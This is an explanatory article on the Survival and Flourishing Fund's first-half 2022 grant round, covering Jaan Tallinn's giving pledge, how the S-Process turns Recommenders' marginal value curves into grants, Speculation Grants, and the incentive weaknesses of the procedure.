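# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round of the first half of 2022

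## The fund, its funder and the terms of the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps wealthy donors find charities to fund. It focuses on the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and much of the money goes to work on existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. SFF ran a grant round called SFF-2022-H1 in the first half of 2022. Five evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, assessed the applications for a single donor, the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. SFF used the S-Process, which combines meetings and software, to turn their ratings into grant amounts. It lists 32 resulting grants, worth about $8.7 million in total.

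The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and arranges for outsiders to evaluate them, and the donors then decide where their money goes. SFF has its own donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and some of its grants pass through other donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives money permanently to a sponsoring charity and then advises the charity on where to send it, but the charity has final legal authority. That is probably why SFF announces "recommendations" where an ordinary foundation would announce grants.

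The fund grew out of earlier grantmaking by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports researchers on existential risk. Until 2019 BERI used Tallinn's donations to make grants to other charities. In August of that year BERI said it would hand this work to other teams, as Griffes (2019) reported on the Effective Altruism Forum in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded BERI, was to oversee the change. He then set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design the S-Process. Within two weeks Habryka (2019) advertised a first round of $1–2 million, open to charities but not individuals, in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*.

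SFF started with a grant of about $2 million from BERI, drawn from Tallinn's donations. SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) names two Funders, Tallinn and SFF itself, but the money for both came from Tallinn.

### Tallinn's priorities and his pledge

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short profile by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He was also an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and sat on its board. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor, though he was far less famous for it than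 Elon Musk.

By early 2022 Tallinn had published a statement of what he wanted to fund, and SFF pointed applicants to it. His main aim was to reduce existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI. He defended this choice by arguing that the problem was important, tractable and neglected, three criteria that effective altruists often use to work out where a donation does the most good.

He argued that existential risk was important because every other charitable cause takes humanity's continued existence for granted. He considered it tractable because relatively few institutions drive technological progress, so a donor has fewer places to reach than with a diffuse problem such as global warming. And the field still received very little money despite a decade of growth. He said he had nothing against popular causes such as education, health care and the arts, but warned that he would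 probably pass over them because they would distract him from existential risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives its Funders' priorities "a guiding role" but leaves the evaluators free to support work outside them, which it says they sometimes do, though applicants could easily have read the priorities as a filter. Tallinn also thought that negative side effects could spoil the expected value of pretty much any project aimed at the far future, because such projects often work through several causal steps. He said so in the comments to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, replying to a reader who had asked in April 2022, while the round was under way, about the risks of open-source software.

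How much he would give was a separate promise. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* he made a public commitment for the five years from 2020 to 2024. The yearly minimum was 20,000 times the lowest price that ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, reached during that year:

- For 2021 the low was $718.11, which made the commitment $14.4 million. Tallinn reported grants of $22 million.
- For 2022 the low was $993.64 and the commitment $19.9 million. He reported $23 million, or $22.9 million after administrative costs.
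- For 2024, the last year of the pledge, the low was $2,100 and the commitment $42 million. He gave $51 million, as he wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

These figures count what he calls endpoint grants, which are meant to exclude money that the recipient passes on to others. The distinction is unclear in practice. He noted that his 2021 total included $1.9 million for organisations that re-grant, and that some of this perhaps should not have been counted, but he was far enough above the minimum that it did not matter.

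The formula is cautious from the donor's side because it uses the year's lowest price, so a crash in ether reduces Tallinn's obligation along with his fortune. Nobody could know the 2022 obligation when SFF opened the round, since the year's low was still to come. The pledge covered all of Tallinn's giving and set no quota for SFF. The $8.7 million of SFF-2022-H1 was a little under two fifths of the giving he reported for the whole year.

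In the spring of 2022, Tallinn saw the capacity to evaluate and place grants as a tighter constraint than money, so money probably did not limit the round. In his report on 2021, he mentioned a large charitable project outside SFF. He expected to need it to reach his totals if ether held its price, because the S-Process alone could not handle that much money. Ether's price fell, and his commitment for 2022 came out below $20 million.

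### The call for applications

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set out the terms in its *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022). It expected to distribute $5–10 million by the end of June 2022. Applications were due on 28 February.

Organisations that applied by 21 February could also ask for a Speculation Grant, an advance that a single person with a budget could approve before the round ended. SFF promised most decisions on these requests by 7 March and most of the money by 7 April. Applying a week before the main deadline might therefore get an organisation money almost three months before the main grants. Each approver could contribute up to $200,000 to an advance, though SFF warned that the sum would probably be smaller.

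SFF also accepted late applications, but evaluators were not obliged to read them, and late applicants could not request an advance. Its *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) had welcomed late applications with the same warning that evaluators might not read them.

The application form was fairly light for a grant application. Applicants named a base request and a maximum request and said what they would do with each amount. They described their plan for impact, gave evidence of past impact, disclosed salaries and roughly what they had spent in the past year, and explained why any obvious funder was missing from their list of supporters. SFF told them that their budget answers did not need much detail and that existing documents would do.

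Legal status was the harder requirement. In the form for the preceding round, *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021), SFF asked applicants to name a charity that would legally receive the money. The charity had to hold 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities, or show that it was the foreign equivalent. SFF warned that applications without either had a good chance of being rejected. A project with no charity of its own could apply through one that agreed to receive the grant for it.

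The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of about 20 people with a budget for Speculation Grants, stated the rule more narrowly when he invited pitches that January. He wrote that a candidate had to be a registered charity in the United States or the United Kingdom, and that giving elsewhere was "possible but difficult" (Aaronson 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*). Still, the receiving charities in the main round include a Czech association, an Israeli one and the University of Toronto.

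Aaronson's invitation also gave readers of his blog who had never heard of SFF a reason to apply, including some who ran organisations with aims far from Tallinn's stated priorities. He asked for small and little-known charities, named mathematics education and endangered species among his interests, and said he did not plan to focus on AI risk because others at SFF already covered it.

### Who paid

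Jaan Tallinn is the only funder named in the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) reported that the Recommenders had worked "for Funder Jaan Tallinn" and listed him as the source of all 32 grants. In the call, SFF had referred to "our largest Funder in this round", which suggests that it expected several. The results page also mentions "Funders" in the plural, but those passages repeat, almost word for word, SFF's text for earlier rounds with several donors.

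Those earlier rounds had other contributors. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, as a Funder in the second half of 2020. He took part in both rounds of 2021, and The Casey and Family Foundation joined for the second. The table compares the two 2021 rounds with SFF-2022-H1. The amounts granted are sums of the entries in SFF's lists, and the estimates come from its calls for applications.

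| Round | Estimate in the call | Granted by Tallinn | Granted by other Funders | Recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-H1 | $9–10 million | $9.5 million | $0.24 million (McCaleb) | 6, of whom 4 named |
| 2021-H2 | $8–12 million | $8.9 million | $0.25 million (McCaleb), $0.5 million (Casey) | 6, of whom 3 named |
| 2022-H1 | $5–10 million | $8.7 million | none | 5, of whom 3 named |

The other donors' departure made little difference to the budget. They had supplied about 2.5 per cent of the money in the first round of 2021 (SFF, *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021) and about 8 per cent in the second (SFF, *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021). But with Tallinn as the only funder in early 2022, no second donor could weigh the evaluators differently or fund an applicant he chose not to support. In the second round of 2021, for instance, the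 Casey foundation gave Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, $500,000 on top of Tallinn's $380,000.

The estimate was also more cautious than before. SFF had advertised $8–12 million for the previous round in its *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), and the new range started $3 million lower. The outcome fell towards the top of the new range. SFF's estimates are not binding and can be far off. For its main round of 2026, in which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz appears alongside Tallinn as a funder, SFF expected to distribute $14–28 million and ended with $63.64 million.

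### The Recommenders

Three of the five Recommenders agreed to let SFF publish their names: Nell Watson, Malo Bourgon and Catherine Olsson. Watson, an engineer and AI ethicist, worked on standards for transparent AI systems at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that had worked on the alignment of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. Olsson did research at the AI company Anthropic. All three came from the AI field, which suited Tallinn's main concern. The other two stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't check them for ties to the applicants.

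Tallinn had a large part in choosing such panels. For the preceding round, he listed people he thought would make good Recommenders and asked whether they would take part. The other Funders gave some input or left the matter to him. He then chose the final group using a source of randomness and several heuristics, including having a variety of perspectives and mixing newcomers with people who had done it before. He probably kept to this method in 2022, but by then there were no other Funders to consult.

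The random draw makes it harder for a donor to assemble exactly the panel he wants, and harder for applicants to guess whom to try to please. But the donor has already picked the candidates, so the draw adds less independence than it may seem to.

It is unclear whether the 2022 panel had the intended mix of new and returning Recommenders. Oliver Habryka, who had advertised the first round in 2019, is among the named Recommenders for that round, 2020-H2 and both 2021 rounds. Watson, Bourgon and Olsson are not named in any of the four. Any returning members must therefore have been among the two anonymous ones, unless one of the three had served before anonymously or in a round outside those four. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names two of the three as Recommenders again, Bourgon in the main track and Watson in a separate track on freedom.

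## How the evaluators' judgements became dollar amounts

The Recommenders used SFF's software to enter how much good they thought each applicant would do with more money, and Tallinn entered how much he wanted to rely on each Recommender. The software then simulated handing out his money in small steps. An applicant's recommended grant was the total it received in the simulation, unless Tallinn changed the amount afterwards.

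The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published an outline of this process and the final amounts for SFF-2022-H1, but not the ratings. Recommenders may share their own ratings if they protect anonymous colleagues' identities and applicants' privacy. Outsiders know about the individual steps mainly from two participants in earlier rounds. One was among the six Recommenders in the preceding round, 2021-H2, and wrote a long account of it. The other summarised the method in the comments on *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until August 23rd* (2021), warning that the summary was from memory and that they had seen only one part of the process. The two accounts agree on the main points, and SFF described the process in nearly the same words for 2021-H2 and 2022-H1, so the 2022 round probably ran in much the same way.

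### From the first reading to the final ratings

The Recommenders first looked through the list of applications and declared their conflicts of interest. At the first meeting they voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation, but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund the organisation. The applicant therefore lost a possible backer, but this rarely prevented a grant, since one other willing Recommender was enough.

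At the same meeting they went over the schedule, worked out who wanted to investigate which applicants, and discussed how to interpret the Funders' goals. Tallinn was available for questions. The Recommenders then went through the list on their own and entered their first ratings.

Recommenders then read background material, held calls with some applicants and wrote notes for one another. They could change their ratings at any time. According to the past participant, not every Recommender had to look at every application in 2021. SFF later became stricter. In a 2026 interview with Chen, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, complained that SFF wanted all Recommenders to read everything, even on subjects they knew nothing about.

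The Recommenders used the later meetings to discuss disagreements. The software showed where their ratings differed most, and they voted on which discussions would be worth having. In the preceding round, the Recommenders held four meetings, one of them optional, and each lasted hours. SFF locked the ratings late in the last meeting. By then the Recommenders were mostly discussing changes that could still affect grant amounts, and they did not revise the ratings of applicants who had no real chance of a grant.

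### What a rating consists of

A Recommender does not propose a grant of, say, $200,000. The rating is a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do given what the organisation has already received. In the preceding round Recommenders set three things for each applicant:

- The first-dollar value, *v*, is the height at which the curve starts.
- The last useful dollar, *L*, is the amount of funding at which the curve reaches zero. More money than that would do no good, in the Recommender's view.
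- The curvature bends the line between those two points. With a curve that bulges outwards, money stays valuable until the organisation is nearly full. With one that sags, the value drops quickly after the first few dollars.

If the Recommender leaves the line straight, the value of the next dollar is

*v* × (1 − *f*/*L*)

where *f* is the amount the organisation has received so far from everyone in the simulation. Take an applicant with a first-dollar value of 10 and a last useful dollar of $400,000. The next dollar is worth 10 at the start, 5 once the applicant has $200,000, and nothing at $400,000.

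Because *f* includes other people's money, a grant from one Recommender also lowers the organisation's value on the others' curves, and they turn to their next choice. Two Recommenders who both think a charity can use $300,000 therefore don't give it $600,000 between them.

The numbers have no unit. A Recommender who multiplied all his first-dollar values by a hundred would direct his money exactly as before, because the software only compares his ratings with each other. As the past participant pointed out, this makes the job less daunting than it sounds. Recommenders don't have to estimate how many lives a dollar saves or what fraction of a catastrophe it averts, only whether it does more good at one organisation than at another.

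But a Recommender has to rate many organisations besides his favourites, because he doesn't know in advance how much money he will direct, and other Recommenders may fund his first choices before he gets to them. Habryka described the result to Chen as a funding order, in which one organisation would get the first $10,000, another the next, and so on over a wide range of possible budgets.

After the preceding round, SFF was planning an update that would let Recommenders draw any downward-sloping curve. It is unclear whether the update was ready for 2022.

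### Taking turns

Before committing, the Funder can read the Recommenders' notes and watch recordings of their discussions. He then rates the Recommenders the same way they rated the applicants, with a first-dollar value, a point at which the value reaches zero and, optionally, some curvature. In 2021-H2, the Recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. Tallinn's ratings of the 2022 panel are unpublished.

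The software then runs through the money in turns of $1,000:

1. The next $1,000 goes to the Recommender whom the Funder's curves value most at that point.
2. That Recommender's curves determine which applicant receives it, namely the one with the highest marginal value.
3. The software moves along the affected curves, and the next turn begins.

In an invented example, Recommenders A and B each direct $300,000 in turns of $100,000. The Funder values them equally, so they alternate, and A goes first. All the curves are straight lines. A gives organisation X a first-dollar value of 10 and a last useful dollar of $400,000. A's figures for Y are 6 and $300,000. B's figures are 9 and $300,000 for Y, and 7 and $400,000 for Z. A has not rated Z, and B assigns no value to X.

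| Turn | Recommender | Value of the next dollar | Goes to | Totals after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X 10, Y 6 | X | X $100,000 |
| 2 | B | Y 9, Z 7 | Y | X $100,000, Y $100,000 |
| 3 | A | X 7.5, Y 4 | X | X $200,000, Y $100,000 |
| 4 | B | Y 6, Z 7 | Z | X $200,000, Y $100,000, Z $100,000 |
| 5 | A | X 5, Y 4 | X | X $300,000, Y $100,000, Z $100,000 |
| 6 | B | Y 6, Z 5.25 | Y | X $300,000, Y $200,000, Z $100,000 |

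X gets half the money although B would have given it nothing. A thinks well of Y but never funds it, because B's first grant to Y lowered its value on A's curve from 6 to 4, and after that X was always the better choice for A. A Recommender's favourites may get their money from someone else, which leaves him funding things further down his list. The past participant had this effect in mind when calling the outcomes counter-intuitive.

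An obvious alternative would be to average the two sets of ratings, counting an unrated organisation as zero, and give each $100,000 of the $600,000 to the organisation with the highest average at that point. Y starts at 7.5, X at 5 and Z at 3.5. Y gets the first payment, which lowers its average to 5, level with X, so X and Y get one each of the next two. X gets the fourth at 3.75. Z gets the fifth at 3.5 and the sixth at 2.625, when X and Y are both at 2.5. Each organisation ends up with $200,000.

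Such large turns distort the comparison a little. With $1,000 turns, A and B would give X about $286,000, Y about $158,000 and Z about $156,000. Averaging would give X about $229,000, Y about $215,000 and Z the same $156,000. Compared with averaging, turn-taking favours X, which one person loves, over Y, which both like. SFF intends this, and explained in its results for the round that the system generally favours applicants whom "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those whom every Recommender is excited to fund.

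Averaging would also let a Recommender gain influence just by writing larger numbers, because it adds A's numbers to B's. Larger numbers give no such advantage under turn-taking, which never combines A's ratings with B's.

SFF has since brought some averaging back. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the equal-weighted average of everyone else's. This synthetic Recommender directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in that round. The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI policy, received $97,000 from it and nothing from any of the panels of human Recommenders. It seems to have had several mild supporters but no strong one. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, got $522,000 from the main panel and nothing from the synthetic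 Recommender. That result is harder to interpret, because the main panel's money may already have used up most of the value on the average curve. As far as SFF's description shows, the 2022 round had no synthetic Recommender.

### Hold

In the preceding round, Recommenders could also choose to leave money unspent. The software listed a virtual organisation called "hold" among the applicants, and Recommenders gave it a curve as they did for real applicants. Money allocated to it returned to the Funder for later rounds. SFF still referred to a hold option in 2025, so the 2022 round almost certainly had one.

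Suppose A in the example had given hold a first-dollar value of 6. His first two turns would still have gone to X, which he valued at 10 and then 7.5. On his third turn, X was down to 5 and Y to 4, both below 6, so the $100,000 would have gone to hold. X would have finished with $200,000, and the Funder would have got $100,000 back.

In effect, "hold" lets each Recommender set their own minimum standard. To set it well, they have to guess what future applicants will be like and how wisely someone else will choose among them. In 2021-H2, any one of the six Recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the budget if they had directed all of it alone. The group came close to spending everything only because its members wanted to fund different things.

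### The Funder moves last

The "simulation" in the S-Process's name refers to the Funder testing different choices after the Recommenders have submitted their curves. He can try relying more on one Recommender and less on another, or giving $3 million instead of $2 million, and the software immediately shows him the resulting grants. The Recommenders don't have to answer new questions, because their curves already cover those cases. Habryka told Chen that in the last step the Funder sets the total with a slider, and can choose zero if the Recommenders' reasoning disappoints him.

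Habryka thought this order mattered for honesty as well as for the donor's peace of mind. A Recommender who expects others to fund a charity might rate it low to save his own money for something else. The Funder sees the notes and ratings before he decides how much to trust their author, so he has a chance to notice this.

Tallinn could also change individual amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that the 2022 process let Funders make "some final adjustments", and that they remain free to make grants the S-Process did not endorse. Every amount the Fund recommended is a multiple of $1,000, as one would expect from $1,000 turns, but rounding would produce the same pattern. Outsiders can't tell which amounts Tallinn altered.

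### Money before the end of the round

The process took months, a long wait for an organisation with staff to pay, so SFF offered Speculation Grants to early applicants. The volunteers who approved these grants, called Speculators, had a combined budget of about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Each could approve a grant without the others' agreement. Aaronson, for example, offered to commit part of his $200,000 to a charity as long as it applied to SFF, nothing disqualifying turned up and no other Speculator had funded it first.

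The charity still had to submit a full application and go through the main round. (In 2022 the advance was optional. By 2025 applicants needed a Speculation Grant to be sure that the main round would consider them at all.) Once the round was over, SFF deducted the advance from the recommended grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives the remaining payment as

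max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

where *Y* is now the amount paid early and *Z* the amount that the round recommends. SFF applied the same rule in 2022, in words. The formula means that the organisation receives whichever of the two amounts is larger, and never has to pay anything back.

The Language Model Safety Fund, for example, had received advances of $150,000 and $190,000, so at least two Speculators must have backed it, given the limit of $200,000 each. Its recommended grant was $582,000, which left $242,000 to pay after subtracting the $340,000 in advances. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, had received an advance of $80,000, but its recommended grant was only $15,000. It kept the $80,000 and received no further payment.

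Nine of the 32 grantees had received advances, totaling $735,000. Five of those advances exceeded the recommended grants, by a total of $135,000. Without that excess, the round's total would have been about $8.6 million instead of $8.7 million.

### How a Speculator's budget changes

Speculators who choose well get more to spend next time. SFF records each advance as an "impact future", a claim on the Speculator's future budget whose size depends on how the main round rates the grant. The idea was part of the programme in 2022, but the detailed description dates from 2025. Some of the details are probably older, since a commenter on SFF's forum notice of late 2022, *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, used two of the formula's terms.

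In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the fictional Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. After the main round, the software uses the Recommenders' curves to calculate how much good the $50,000 did. It measures this in "first dollars", where the most valuable dollar that Tallinn granted in the round counts as $1 and all the others count for less. If Alice is also a Recommender, the software removes her own ratings first. Her grant turns out to be worth $33,000.

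Tallinn then decides how much budget to hand back to all the Speculators together, and they share it in proportion to the value of their grants:

new budget from a grant = value of the grant × (Tallinn's total ÷ value of all the Speculators' grants)

In the example, Tallinn's total is three times the value of all the grants, so Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her budget is now $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that shows how much SFF plans to listen to her. SFF does not consider it binding, and Alice never receives the money.

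With a multiplier of three, Alice would break even on a $50,000 grant worth about $16,700 in first dollars, a third of the best possible rating. With a multiplier of one, almost any grant would shrink her budget. Tallinn's choice of multiplier therefore determines whether the programme as a whole grows or shrinks, while the Recommenders' ratings determine who gains within it. SFF put the programme's combined budget at about $10 million in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, and in 2025 at about $20 million, shared by some 40 Speculators.

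A Speculator who wants a bigger budget has to predict what the next panel will like. SFF also lets Speculators ignore that and spend on things the panel is unlikely to value, as Aaronson seems to have done. He explained later that year, in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, that he had divided his $200,000 among nine programmes that teach mathematics and science to schoolchildren. Three of them appear in the round's results, namely a specialist school in Maine, a mathematics programme in Ghana and AddisCoder, which teaches programming in Ethiopia. Together they had received $70,000 in advances, and each received a $5,000 recommendation in the main round.

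## Where the procedure can go wrong

The Recommender who wrote about the preceding round, 2021-H2, is also the main source on the weaknesses of the S-Process. The Recommender praised the rest of the panel for cooperating and taking the job seriously, but thought the rules gave applicants and Recommenders some bad incentives. The same problems probably applied in SFF-2022-H1, but this is hard to check without access to the applications and ratings.

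### One supporter is enough

An applicant needs only one Recommender's support to get funded. In 2021 the other Recommenders could rate it no lower than zero, so the software treated a project they found pointless the same as one they found dangerous.

When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic person decides, and that person may be mistaken. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each Recommender has a 10 per cent chance of badly misjudging a harmful project, independently of the others. With five Recommenders, the chance that at least one misjudges it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With twelve, the number SFF used in 2024 and 2025, the chance is about 72 per cent.

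The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accepts this risk on purpose. It designed the process to give participants "a lot of freedom and autonomy", and requiring everyone's agreement would probably shut out unusual projects. The former Recommender thought doubts about competence already pushed the 2021 panel towards safe projects with concrete results, even though many of the projects most worth trying will probably fail.

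Discussion was the main check. Many organisations that had a supporter at first but that other Recommenders considered harmful ended up without a grant. Discussion could also lead a critic to drop their opposition. The former Recommender initially expected Ought, a non-profit building research tools on the language model GPT-3, to do harm, but became unsure enough to stop opposing it, and Ought received $542,000.

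Tallinn is the other check. He can move money away from a Recommender whose choices worry him, or leave that person out of future panels. But moving the money also takes it from everything else the Recommender supports. To stop just one bad grant, he has to notice it and change the amount by hand.

### From the veto to the asterisk

In the first round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), each Recommender could veto the panel's endorsement of a grant. The Funder could still make the grant, but SFF would leave it off the public list. The same rule applied in the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2021. It let Recommenders avoid publicly endorsing a grant they disliked, but it also hid the most disputed grants from readers.

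The 2021-H2 panel agreed unanimously to give up the veto. Anyone who had a veto and did not use it would have seemed to approve of the grant, and without vetoes the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could publish a complete list. The former Recommender would otherwise have felt obliged to veto the AI Objectives Institute, whose political aims they considered harmful. SFF listed the institute's $485,000 grant without any sign of disagreement.

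An asterisk on a grant means that a Recommender wanted to disendorse it publicly, and additional asterisks mark further objections. The practice seems to have begun with SFF-2022-H1.

| Round | What an objector could do | Grants with asterisks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4, 2020-H2, 2021-H1 | Keep the grant off the public list | No asterisks yet |
| 2021-H2 | Argue against it in discussion | No asterisks yet |
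| 2022-H1 | Add a public asterisk | Earth Law Center, $100,000 |
| 2022-H2, 2023-H1, 2023-H2 | Same | None |
| 2024 | Same | Charter Cities Institute, $119,000 (two asterisks) |
| 2025 | Same | Ovelle Bio, $667,000 (two); Zig Zag Technology, $30,000 (one) |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) and *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) both note that there were no asterisks. The fund also reported none for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

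Earth Law Center is an American environmental group that promotes legal rights for nature. Its single asterisk in 2022 means that one of the five Recommenders objected, but SFF did not say which one or why. The group had also received $30,000 in SFF's first round, when any one of the six Recommenders could have kept it off the list, but none did.

An asterisk does not reduce the grant. It also brings back the problem that led the 2021 panel to drop the veto, because a Recommender who could object but stays silent may again seem to approve. Objecting is easier than it used to be, however, because the grant stays visible and the objector can remain anonymous. The absence of asterisks on the other 31 grants of 2022 is therefore some evidence that nobody strongly opposed them, but it is weak, because a Recommender might dislike a grant and still not want to damage a small charity's reputation.

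Nobody outside the process can tell how many Recommenders supported each grant in 2022, or which projects lost support during discussion. The Recommenders could reveal some of this by publishing their own ratings, which SFF allows.

### Asking for more

Applicants who ask for more money tend to get more, even if their work is no better. This is partly because, by default, Recommenders get a straight line in which the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at the last useful dollar, *L*. Once an organisation has received $50,000, its next dollar is worth 95 per cent as much as the first if *L* is $1 million, but only 50 per cent as much if *L* is $100,000.

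Suppose one Recommender funds an organisation until its next dollar is worth no more than the best alternative, whose value is *c*. With a first-dollar value of *v*, the grant comes to

*L* × (1 − *c*/*v*)

Doubling *L* always doubles the grant. If *c* is 5, doubling *v* from 10 to 20 raises the grant only from 50 to 75 per cent of *L*. If the Recommender has so much money that *c* falls to 1, the same doubling raises it only from 90 to 95 per cent. So when money is plentiful, the grant depends far more on how much the organisation can spend than on how good the Recommender thinks it is. This fits the former Recommender's impression that the 2021 round was close to a pass-or-fail test, in which organisations that passed got about as much as they could plausibly use.

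An honest applicant with a modest plan does badly under this formula. If it can use $200,000 and *c* is half of *v*, it gets $100,000. If it persuades the Recommender that it could use $400,000, perhaps by saying that this would save it from raising money next year, it gets the $200,000 it needed. The former Recommender regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, and blamed the default curves and the institute's reasonable request.

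Disagreement within the panel can raise the amount further. If Recommenders disagree about how much an organisation can use, those with low estimates stop early and the one with the highest can carry on. This resembles an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize's value.

Recommenders can use the curvature setting to correct for this. The former Recommender considered extreme curvature a hack and thought the panel had not corrected for the problem nearly enough. SFF's planned update to the curves would make correction easier, but a large request could still influence what Recommenders consider a normal grant.

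The obvious test for 2022 would be to compare the grants with the base and maximum requests on the application forms, which SFF has not published. Applicants could release their own forms, but a fair test would also need those of applicants who got nothing.

A later change discourages exaggeration. SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. An organisation can claim the money the Funder pledges only by raising donations elsewhere, and applicants who accept this arrangement get a boost in the algorithm. SFF recommended $9.71 million of that year's $34.33 million as matching pledges. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, could claim 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000.

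An organisation that overstates its needs must now persuade other donors as well. But SFF's stated aims were to diversify funding and make organisations less dependent on SFF, and the boost may favour organisations that are already good at raising money.

### Leaving a favourite to someone else

The earlier invented example shows how a Recommender can gain by underrating a shared favourite, the trick that Habryka wanted Funders to watch for. B likes Y best but knows that A likes it too. Suppose B gives Y a first-dollar value of 5 instead of his true 9. With $1,000 turns, A makes up only part of the money that B withholds from Y, and B spends what he saves on Z.

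| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | $286,000 | $158,000 | $156,000 |
| B understates Y | $255,000 | $118,000 | $227,000 |
| Shared choice funded first | $178,000 | $244,000 | $178,000 |

The trick does about 3.5 per cent more good than honest reporting when measured on B's true curves, but about 9 per cent less on A's. If A also marked Y down in the hope that B would pay, Y would lose even more.

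The temptation grows towards the end of the round, when Recommenders can see roughly where the money will go. The former Recommender felt it most when another panellist was about to fund something harmful, but believed that everyone had resisted it in 2021. The signs that someone had given in would be a low rating next to notes full of praise, or a rating that drops just before the deadline. In 2022, only people with access to the notes and each version of the ratings could look for these signs.

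The former Recommender proposed two remedies. One was to let Recommenders enter negative ratings, which the rest of the panel would see. These would distinguish harmful projects from useless ones, and the other Recommenders could decide whether to change their own ratings. Negative ratings work better as a warning than as part of the calculation. It would be risky for the software to subtract them automatically, because Recommenders' scales have no common unit. One person might enter −10 to express mild doubt and another to express horror, and anyone could block a grant by entering a large enough negative number. An asterisk conveys some of the same information, but readers see it only after the Funder has settled the amount.

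The second remedy was to start with the organisations that most Recommenders would fund if each controlled the whole budget, and to fund those before the Recommenders take turns. The proposal did not specify how much to give them. In the example, A alone would give Y about $244,000 out of $600,000, and B would give it slightly more. The last row of the table shows the result if the software first gives Y the $244,000 that both support and then splits the rest. B would have almost no reason to understate Y's value, and the software would never have to compare B's numbers with A's.

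However, the remedy moves X, which only A likes, from first place to a tie for last. It would weaken the preference for a single enthusiast that SFF built into the system. SFF would also have to choose how many supporters count as "most".

SFF's later synthetic mean Recommender partly achieves the same goal. In 2025 SFF weighted the average so that each Recommender had equal influence, which probably stops people from dominating it by entering large numbers. The synthetic Recommender directed $3.58 million that year, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. But averaging does not solve the problem of harm. Ovelle Bio received $108,000 from the synthetic Recommender despite having two asterisks. If its opponents could not rate it below zero, the average counted their opposition as indifference.

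### Little time and familiar names

The 2021 Recommenders did not have time to examine every reasonable applicant. Usually one person looked into an organisation, for a few hours at most, and some large grants rested on very little research. Panellists relied on their existing impressions and on the opinions of people they trusted. This helped organisations with ties to effective altruism, and most of the money went to organisations whose application titles mentioned the movement or its institutions.

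The case of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for ways to feed people after a nuclear war, shows how long a proper check can take. Critics said that its estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war ignored the decades that had passed without one, and that it had not corrected the error when told. The former Recommender thought this had probably reduced its grant, which still came to $979,000. ALLFED disputed the criticism at first. It revised its figures after its director and the former Recommender spoke by phone for several hours, but this was well after the panel had made its decisions.

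At least ten of the round's 32 grantees had appeared on SFF's public lists from earlier rounds, and they received about 28 per cent of the recommended money. Past grantees therefore did not crowd out everyone else. The Recommenders may still have known many of the newcomers personally, and without a list of rejected applicants, nobody can tell whether applicants they didn't know had a worse chance.

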